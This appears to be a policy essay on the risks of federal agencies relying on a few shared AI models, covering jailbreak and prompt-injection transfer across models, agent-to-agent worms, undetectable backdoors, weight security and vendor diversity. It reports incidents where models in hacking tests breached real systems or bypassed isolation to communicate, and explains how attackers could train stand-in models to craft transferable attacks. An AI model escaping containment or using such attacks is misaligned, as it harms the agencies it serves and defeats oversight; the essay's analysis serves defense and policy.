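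The majority in Washington in effect accepted the corrupted-supplier argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work. He added that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

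In the Anthropic case, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If that reasoning is sound, it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train and update their models. Replacing one vendor with three reduces the harm any one of them can do, but the Pentagon then has to trust three companies' training and updates.

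In late November the Pentagon could still exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

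Civilian agencies can buy Claude because the Washington ruling does not cover them. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that their use of it grew about twentyfold in the year to October 2026 and that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use it. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the order to all agencies had little lasting effect outside the Pentagon.

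### A faster withdrawal

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude, which kept working in the meantime. A serious flaw might leave no time for such a transition. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. It is unclear whether this included any copies on classified networks. Anthropic later resumed selling its Fable models, but customers who relied on either model in June needed a replacement immediately.

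## The case that shared AI models are a different problem

Windows in 2003 and Orion in 2020 may be poor guides to the risks of a shared AI model. The vendor can correct a hosted model for every customer at once, models do not copy themselves from machine to machine, and a plain chat assistant can only write text. Agencies also set up the same model in different ways, and a few rich developers may protect their products better than hundreds of IT departments could. These differences make shared models look safer than the precedents suggest, but they also look less safe in one respect, because nobody can check a model as thoroughly as ordinary software.

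### Repairing every copy at once

Slammer spread through computers whose owners had ignored a patch for six months. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install.

The repair that followed the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is unusually well documented, with dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released the model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and imposed the export controls on June 12. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, so Anthropic had a fix within 18 days of the order.

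Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It reported that all eight other models it tested, some of them much weaker, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

Eighteen days is fast compared with repairs during the worms of 2003 but slow for a company that controls every copy. OpenAI took 14 hours to close an ordinary software vulnerability that outside researchers had reported, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). Talks with the government must have taken some of the 18 days, but models are also technically harder to repair. If a program fails to check the length of a file name, a programmer can add the check, but a model has no equivalent line of code to fix. Its developer can train it on examples of the attack, which changes numbers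 throughout the weights and may not stop a slightly different attack. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights alone and put a better filter around the model.

The filter Anthropic chose for Fable 5 also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Test results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show how much a vendor may depend on its filters. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. With blocking switched off, the best one let an attacker solve 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost exactly what the model could do without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10%, and after further changes, none. OpenAI had stopped this one attack,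 but the 83% suggests that the model's own training did almost nothing against it, so a copy of the weights without the filters would still be vulnerable.

Many other repairs have not lasted. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported that researchers in Italy had got 31 AI systems to ignore their limits by putting requests into verse, years after developers had started closing such loopholes. It also reported that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so that developers cannot fix it, as Geer suspected attackers of doing with software flaws.

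Filters go out of date too. Piet and Chow (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, found that detectors trained once did poorly against newer jailbreaks. When the researchers retrained their detector every week on its own labels, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. *Rapid Response* (2024) had already described how a developer can use a few examples of a new jailbreak to update a filter so that it also blocks related ones. So a vendor can keep up with known attacks, but only by continuing to update the filter.

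Isolated copies would therefore fall behind. A classified network that receives new filters every three months would miss about a dozen weekly updates between deliveries. Even copies outside the vendor's own service can lag. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1 and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

Agencies that use the hosted version can get a fix faster than agencies could in 2003, but the fix is likely to be narrower than a software patch.

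### Spread between agents

Geer and his co-authors feared worms mainly because each infected computer attacked others. A model that answers a question does not send anything to another model. Even if twenty agencies have the same weakness, an attacker still has to get a malicious input to each of them separately.

Agents weaken this argument because they read what other agents write. The email assistants that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024 passed hidden instructions from one to the next. The researchers' later experiments, summarized in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one setup, about one in five emails that an infected assistant wrote compromised a new assistant.

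At that rate, an assistant that writes to ten others infects about two of them, so the outbreak grows. After 20 steps in a chain, the instructions still copied themselves and caused harm nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Both models are now old. The assistants also stored incoming mail automatically and used it when writing new messages, which an agency could forbid. The experiment shows that such a worm is possible, but it is not evidence that one has ever spread through public email.

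More recent work is more reassuring. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them tries to persuade others. Six agents worked together on a programming project. The researchers gave one of them a belief and a desire to spread it, but let it only send private messages to the others. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a deep love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the idea that AI systems should dominate humans.

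The harmless beliefs spread easily in most of the models tested. The belief in AI supremacy took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the infected agent could reach the other agents only through one intermediary, the belief rarely spread past it. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely.

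Papadopoulos and colleagues called the risk "real but currently limited". They needed another AI model to rewrite their messages over many rounds before the messages spread well, and a message that worked on one model or network often failed on another. All four researchers had ties to Anthropic, whose models did well, but OpenAI's did well too. A group of six agents is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands on GenAI.mil, and nobody knows whether larger groups would give more persuasive messages a chance to develop.

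Keeping agents apart may be harder than it sounds. In tests that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, several research models bypassed controls meant to isolate them and found ways to communicate through OpenAI's internal package-management software, according to Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI*. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, so ordinary office agents are much less likely to do this.

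On this evidence, a cascade among agents is a much weaker threat today than Slammer was in 2003. But a shared weakness can still do widespread harm without a cascade. A dishonest bidder who already sends documents to twenty agencies could exploit the same weakness in each agency's model directly.

### What a model can reach

Orion was valuable to the SolarWinds intruders because it had accounts on equipment across an agency's network. A chat assistant without tools has no such accounts. It may give an employee bad advice or a false summary, which the employee may notice, but it cannot change a setting or copy a file.

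The difference disappears as agencies connect models to other software. An agent that can reconfigure servers is in much the same position as Orion was, and an attacker who can steer the agent can use whatever access the agency has given it. The agency therefore largely determines how far an intruder can get, whichever model it uses.

Developers have made their models harder for attackers to steer. OpenAI scores its models on known prompt injections, and a perfect score is 1. On attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship that summer. On stronger attacks through web searches and other tools, it rose from 0.423 to 0.910. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one in eleven of the stronger attacks still worked. Attackers can also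 invent new attacks, which this test doesn't cover.

Several incidents in 2026 show what models with tools can do even when no outsider is steering them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking skills and found three cases in which a model had reached the internet and got into a real organization's systems. The test environments had been set up wrongly, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers.

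The UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test on simulated networks. OpenAI reported that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's model.

Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, and the testers had asked for hacking, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent that processes travel claims would misbehave. But they make it hard to argue that models are harmless because they only produce text.

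Agencies may also misjudge which permissions are safe. Administrators usually consider read permission less dangerous than write permission, since reading a file cannot damage it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that for systems built on language models, reading can be the more dangerous of the two, because whatever a model reads may contain instructions. If an agent can read public comments on a proposed rule and also send email, an attacker could submit a comment with instructions that get the agent to send email on the attacker's behalf. A cautious agency might let one agent read the comments and another send the email, but it would still have to be careful about what the first passes to the second.

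### Ranum's argument again

Ranum's objection, that Windows machines with different settings were not a monoculture, applies equally to agencies that set up the same model differently.

The evidence for this argument is probably better than it was in 2003. In the experiment with the six agents, a few words of warning determined whether an agent adopted a harmful idea or ignored it. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible than those with work to do. Two agencies using models with identical weights could therefore face very different risks.

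Vendors also vary the safeguards they supply. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable much stronger filters because it was for general use. OpenAI allows vetted security researchers and biologists to make some requests that it blocks for everyone else. These filters mostly screen for dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, so their differences may not matter much to someone trying to make a model recommend the wrong contractor.

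Geer replied that a monoculture only needs enough machines with a flaw in common. His argument is about contagion, and it still holds for agents that write to each other. The email assistant that infects two of the ten others it writes to would infect an average of only 0.8 if 60% of the assistants had a warning in their instructions that protected them completely. The outbreak would then die out, sparing most of the assistants without a warning as well.

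An attack that does not spread, such as hidden text in a contractor's bid, has no threshold, so variation only reduces the damage in proportion. Ranum's argument therefore doesn't rule out harm, even without Geer's reply.

Attackers can partly overcome variation by trying more than once. Suppose the bidder writes three different hidden texts, each of which works at 40% of agencies, and their chances of success are independent. Then 78% of agencies (1 − 0.6³), or about 16 of 20, would be vulnerable to at least one text. If the same agencies resist all three, the bidder still succeeds at only 8. Knowing how much instructions and filters vary among federal agencies would help, but neither the agencies nor the vendors have published this.

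### A few well-defended companies

In 2003 the security of the country's computers depended on millions of owners, many of whom did not know what a patch was. The most capable AI models are now in the hands of a few companies. These companies can hire security specialists that a small agency could not afford, and the government can check a few companies more easily than it could check hundreds.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, though, and testing a model doesn't show how well a company guards its weights.

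Anthropic is one of the companies that have described in some detail how they protect their weights. In May 2025 it listed measures such as requiring two people to authorize certain actions and controlling what software can run on employees' computers. It also limits how fast data can leave its network. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives staff time in which they might notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying out a terabyte would take more than eleven days. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time", so it had not reached them when the paper was written.

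Anthropic designed these protections against non-state attackers. That is a large gap for government customers, because state hackers carried out both the SolarWinds breach and the mail theft of 2023.

An outside estimate from 2026 is no better. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, put the leading developers at about level 3 on a security scale from the research organization RAND. At that level, a company can disrupt attacks by criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not by a well-equipped state. The post also recounted a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Unauthorized use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, but the episode shows that a developer has to watch its contractors as well as its own staff.

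Three researchers in India tested OpenAI's defenses more directly, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported. They worked for a small company, Hacktron AI, and took part in OpenAI's bug bounty program. They first got into the server for OpenAI's public forum through a flaw in how it handled uploaded images. A flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, InfoCity wrote. The operation took less than three days and cost under $3,000 in fees for Claude.

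The researchers reached internal resources, including a software repository, but did not steal source code, and none of these accounts mentions access to model weights. The weights may well be better protected, but the SolarWinds breach showed that intruders who reach a supplier's internal systems can spend a year looking for a way to their target.

Developers' written commitments offer little reassurance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the safety policies of twelve developers and listed security for model weights as a common element. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies and found many of the promises too vague to show whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, which implies a median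 of about 18%. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so a company with a low score might still guard its weights well.

Outside testers also have less time with new models before launch than they used to. One expert told Axios that they once had about five weeks and now sometimes have as little as five days (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

It is thus reasonable to hope that concentrated defense works, but nobody outside the companies can yet verify that it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed that independent auditors see developers' confidential information and publish their conclusions about safety and security. RAND's options include a government program to authorize developers for federal use. A good audit would greatly strengthen the case for relying on a few suppliers, but a break-in at one of them would still affect far more agencies than a break-in at one IT department.

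### What inspection can prove

After the breach, SolarWinds chose to check its software by comparing separate builds of the same source code. No one can check a frontier model in quite the same way.

The closest thing to a simple check is a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A vendor can send a model to a classified network and the hash by a separate route. If the network's staff calculate the same hash from their copy, the copy is identical to the file the vendor hashed. *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (2018) suggested repeating the calculation periodically to detect later tampering.

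The hash has to cover everything in the model file. Besides the weights, the file may contain a description of how the computer combines them. *ShadowLogic* (2025) demonstrated a backdoor that changed only this description, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched.

A matching hash doesn't show that the model was safe when the vendor released it. If an intruder had planted a backdoor during training, the vendor would have calculated the hash from the corrupted model, and every agency's copy would have matched it. SolarWinds' signature failed in the same way, because the company signed an update that already contained the attackers' code.

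A hash mismatch is not very informative either. As *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, any change to the weights changes the hash. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT further for military use, the new model's hash would be completely different from the public one's, whether the extra training was extensive or trivial. Other tools can use the weights themselves to show that one model probably descends from another. But *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that knowing where a model came from "is not a certificate of benign behavior".

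Training a model again from the same data would be the equivalent of rebuilding Orion from its source code. That is extremely expensive for a frontier model, and tiny differences in the order of the calculations can produce different weights. A developer could instead keep detailed records that let others verify the training, but models already on the market generally lack them. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the training data, which would prove that a developer had used the data it named, but not that the data were clean. The 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 study would have passed this check.

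| Check | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole model file | The copy is identical to the vendor's | Whether the vendor's version was clean |
| Hash of the training data | The developer used the data it named | Whether those data were poisoned |
| Analysis of the model's origin | It probably descends from a certain earlier model | Whether somebody added a backdoor |
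| Comparison of two versions' weights | Which numbers changed | What the changes do |
| Tests of behavior | The model behaved well on the inputs tried | How it behaves on all other inputs |

Tests of behavior are unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger by chance. If the trigger is one sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. A tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Testers can do better if they have some idea what an attacker would want, but they cannot rule out a trigger they haven't thought of.

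Theoretical work suggests that studying a model's weights may not always reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) described models that behave like the original except on a few inputs the attacker can choose. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proved that, for one class of networks, clean and backdoored models are nearly indistinguishable even to someone who can see every weight.

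The proof measures the difference by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that never overlap. If an inspector receives a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, the best possible method, however much computing power it uses, gives the right answer with probability ½ + ε/2, where ε is this distance. With an ε of 0.02, the inspector would be right at most 51% of the time.

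The proof does not cover the language models that agencies use, and real attackers may be clumsier than the theory assumes. Comparing software with a clean build finds only what somebody added after the programmers wrote the code, so even a perfect comparison would have missed the flaw behind Slammer, which was in Microsoft's own code. Models are therefore at their greatest disadvantage relative to software when someone deliberately tampers with the product at the supplier, as happened with Orion.

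Most agencies cannot make even the simplest of these checks, because a customer of a hosted model has no file to hash. The customer has to take the vendor's word that the model answering its requests today is the one it tested last month.

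## Whether different AI models fail independently

Adding a second product, the remedy proposed in 2003, helps only if it lacks the flaw that attackers exploit in the first. Public records of software flaws gave a rough idea of how often two operating systems share one. No comparable records seem to exist for AI models, and nobody has measured q, the chance that attackers also break a second model in a year when they break the first. The available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers either give many models the same questions and compare their mistakes, or test whether an attack that works on one model also works on another.

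### Algorithmic monoculture

The phrase "algorithmic monoculture" comes from research on decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) formalized the idea. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring program can look like the best choice to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off, because all the organizations make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied applicants whom every employer rejects, and suggested that models built from the same parts, such as the same training data, tend to give the same results. If so, employers that buy seemingly different products may still reject the same people.

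Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, concluding that the common objections fail and that the others are not decisive. But they were writing about areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. Their conclusion does not show that agencies are safe from an attacker who searches for an input that every agency's model will mishandle.

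### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and one with 349. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. It ignored the questions both got right, since any two good models will agree on those.

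On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the other leaderboard, most questions had ten possible answers. Random choice among the wrong ones would have produced about 13% agreement, but the average was 42%.

Buying models from different companies made surprisingly little difference to how often they agreed. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. In a study of more than 130 models, described in The Decoder, Goel and colleagues also found that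 models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This matters for government because agencies want the most capable models.

In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An agency that bought both for variety might have got almost the same model twice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns for this reason that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system is.

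Kim and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in these comparisons with chance, which is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose three quarters of the people who miss a question choose the same wrong answer and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two people who both miss the question would then agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), even if they had never met. That is almost exactly the average for the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions are included.

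That objection matters to anyone trying to show that developers have made their models too similar, but less to an official who asks several models the same question, as GenAI.mil now allows. If two models give the same plausible but wrong answer, the second appears to confirm the first, whatever the reason they agree.

Two further results suggest that different models do help, but less than one would hope:

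- **Programs.** Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts, as Knight and Leveson had found with students in 1986. Taking the majority answer of five models brought less than half the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).
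- **Résumés.** Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% of them would get no interview at all (0.75^20). When each employer used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those may simply have been poor candidates.

### Why 60% is not q

In the earlier calculation, q is how often the second model goes wrong when the first one does. Kim and colleagues' 60% can't be used as q because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

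Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions. In one case, only ten of the missed questions are the same, and the models give the same wrong answer to six of them. In another, they miss the same 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60. In both cases, the models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. But when the first model fails, the second also fails 10% of the time in one case and 100% in the other.

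Quiz questions are also fixed, while an attacker can search for questions that both models will miss and needs only one that works. On the other hand, a model can be bad at law questions and still be good at ignoring instructions hidden in an email. Trying the same attack on several models is therefore a better test of whether they fail together under deliberate attack.

### Attacks tried on a second model

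Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, an automatic method for building attacks on models whose weights are available. It adds a string of characters to a request and keeps replacing them, using the model's own calculations to find replacements that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense. Such attacks would be especially worrying if they transferred to other models, because an attacker could build one on a free model and use it on a hosted model whose weights are secret.

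Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested whether attacks that work on one AI model also work on others, using agents that handled simulated email, bank accounts and travel bookings. They built attacks on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tried some of the successful ones on seven other models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a similar test with four generations of Google's open-weight model Gemma.

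In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on others, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. The paper warned of "a risk of correlated failures". In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) put the share of attacks that work on other models at 15% to 50%.

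*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, including the model each attack had originally beaten.

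| Test | Model the attack first worked on | Success on that model | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 61% or 48%, depending on the version of the attack | 22–36% on larger Qwen models; under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5; 2% or 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | One generation of Gemma | 12–34% | 1–8% on other generations |
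| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | About 50% or more | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5; 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The nonsense strings barely worked outside the family of models they came from. Attacks in ordinary language worked on other models much more often. One that beats a very robust model will probably beat a weaker one too, but an attack on a weak model rarely works on a strong one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, stressed the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

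The contest results may overstate how well attacks transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so some attacks had in effect already been tested on several models. Only 44 attacks in the rerun came from Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the 44–81% range rather uncertain. Developers have also released newer models since. Attacks from the whole set worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

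### A test on models from late 2026

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested 14 newer models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by replaying attacks from a contest. In the contest, people had tried to persuade an AI agent at a simulated bank to send money to a recipient it was not supposed to pay.

Of 2,809 attacks on agents that could pay some recipients but not others, 73 beat at least one model when replayed in full. Of these, 33 beat exactly one model, 28 beat two, eight beat three, three beat four and one beat five.

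By a rough estimate from these counts, a random attack from the set beat a random model about 0.33% of the time. If an attack had beaten one model, the chance that it also beat another was about 9.5%, nearly thirty times as high. The models' failures are therefore far from independent, although an attack that beat one model still usually failed against another.

The estimate rests on very few people's work, since one participant's session produced almost half of the forbidden payments. About four fifths of those payments came from one trick, a forged confirmation that somebody had already checked the recipient. An exact message rarely worked on many models, but this trick worked on seven models from five developers and failed on the other seven. Counting only exact messages leaves out attackers who understand why a message succeeded and can reword it for the next model.

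### Why models have flaws in common

All the models in these tests are vulnerable to prompt injection for the same reason. Developers put the user's request and any material the model reads into a single stream of text, with only markers to show which is which. This shared weakness is somewhat like the 2008 flaw in TCP, which affected many operating systems because they followed the same design.

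Developers also use similar methods to teach their models to follow instructions. CAISI suggested that shared weaknesses in instruction-following may explain why some families of attacks often work on other models and in other scenarios. In the 2026 contest, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the pretense that the agent was in a simulation, covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

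Similar training data probably contribute as well, since developers draw on much of the same public text. Developers publish little about their data, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

There is better evidence that models become more alike when one learns from another's output. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly 20 open-weight models represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly, then checked how much two models' lists overlapped. When the overlap was large, a jailbreak that was strong on one model was more likely to work on the other.

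They then trained three "student" models on the answers of other "teacher" models to 52,000 harmless instructions. After this training, the students represented text more as their teachers did, and jailbreaks developed against the students worked better on the teachers, even though the training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

Because this is an experiment, it shows a cause and not just a correlation, but only for open models much smaller than today's frontier models. It also shows how an attacker who cannot get a hosted model's weights could collect the model's harmless answers, train a stand-in on them, and practice attacks on the stand-in in private.

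Safety training makes models' failures more independent. Even between successive generations of Gemma, which come from one company, most attacks that worked on one generation failed on another. Models from different developers also differ widely in how often attacks succeed. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these figures about its own model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

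### The twenty agencies with AI models

Suppose the earlier example involved AI models instead of operating systems. There are twenty agencies, and each model again has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that attackers find and use against every agency using that model. With two models, ten agencies use each. The table also includes the earlier case where agencies are linked, and an attacker who has broken one model has a 20% chance of getting into the agencies that use the other.

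| | All twenty fall, no links | All twenty fall, with links | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two models, q = 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 19% |
| Two models, q = 50% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Two models, q = 90% | 9% | 9.4% | 11% |

If q is low, a second model protects very well against losing every agency at once, even if links between agencies undo some of that protection. At 50%, a second model is still worth having if it is cheap. At 90%, the government would pay for a second model, with its own testing and training, and get almost no extra security.

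The right value of q depends a lot on the attacker. If the dishonest contractor who hides instructions in a bid finds one text that works on ChatGPT and sends it unchanged to every agency, the payments test suggests a q of roughly 10% for the agencies using another developer's model. The contest results suggest a higher value.

If an attacker has ten different texts and each has an independent 10% chance of working on the other model, the chance that at least one works is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). His texts will probably resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. But he can buy access to both models, keep trying until he has a text that works on each, and hide both texts in the same bid. Charney made this point about worms in 2004, and the tactic is easier now because a hidden instruction takes much less work to write than a worm. Against an attacker that determined, q could be close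 to 90%.

### When one model is much weaker

The table assumes that both models are equally easy to break, which the tests contradict. Suppose a robust model has a 2% chance of failing each year and a weak one has a 20% chance. Suppose also, following the pattern in the 2026 contest, that when attackers break the robust model, they break the weak one 70% of the time. Both then fail in 1.4% of years. The robust model therefore fails in only 7% of the years in which the weak one does, so q depends on which model one starts from.

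If all twenty agencies use the robust model, all of them are compromised in 2% of years, for an average of 0.4 agencies a year. If half of them switch to the weak model, all twenty are compromised in 1.4% of years, but at least one is compromised in 20.6%, and the average rises to 2.2 agencies a year. The switch slightly reduces the chance of a total failure but makes partial failures much more common. A second model is therefore a good security measure only if it is nearly as hard to break as the first.

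These figures cover malicious inputs, and tampering at the supplier may look quite different. If intruders alter one developer's model, as they altered Orion, another developer's model will usually be unaffected, so q is low. But poisoned pages on the public internet could end up in several developers' training data, and then q might be high even though the companies are unconnected.

An agency can also use a simple program, rather than another language model, as a second safeguard. Uchibeke ran the same attacks with a program that compared each payment with a list of allowed recipients before letting it through. Without the program, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. With it, they made none in 69,297, while more than 25,000 permitted payments still went through. Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, and the result covers only payments in a simulated bank. The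 program worked because it never read the attacker's message, so the wording could not affect the check. For tasks with clear rules, a program like this is probably better protection than a second model, but it would be much less useful to an official who needs to know whether a summary is accurate.

### Outages and withdrawals

A second vendor can be worth having even if q is high, because agencies also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to flaws. A data center may fail, or the government may fall out with a vendor, as it did with Anthropic. Two models that obey the same malicious instructions can still run on different companies' computers under different contracts.

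Suppose each vendor's service is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. An agency with one vendor would be without a model for about 88 hours a year, while an agency that can switch between two vendors would be without one for less than an hour (0.01% of the year). This calculation does not depend on the value of q for attacks.

The risk of both services failing together depends instead on whether they share something else, such as a cloud host or a library like LiteLLM that connects the agency to both. The agency must also be able to use the second model right away, which means clearing it for the same networks, connecting it to the same data and testing it on the agency's own work beforehand. When the Pentagon banned Claude, it had not cleared Gemini to take over.

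If agencies have to switch off a model because attackers are exploiting it, q matters again, since the replacement may have the same flaw. Even if it does, the two vendors are unlikely to finish their repairs on the same day. If one needs three days and the other 18, an agency with access to both goes without a model for three days, while an agency that depends on the slower vendor goes without one for 18.
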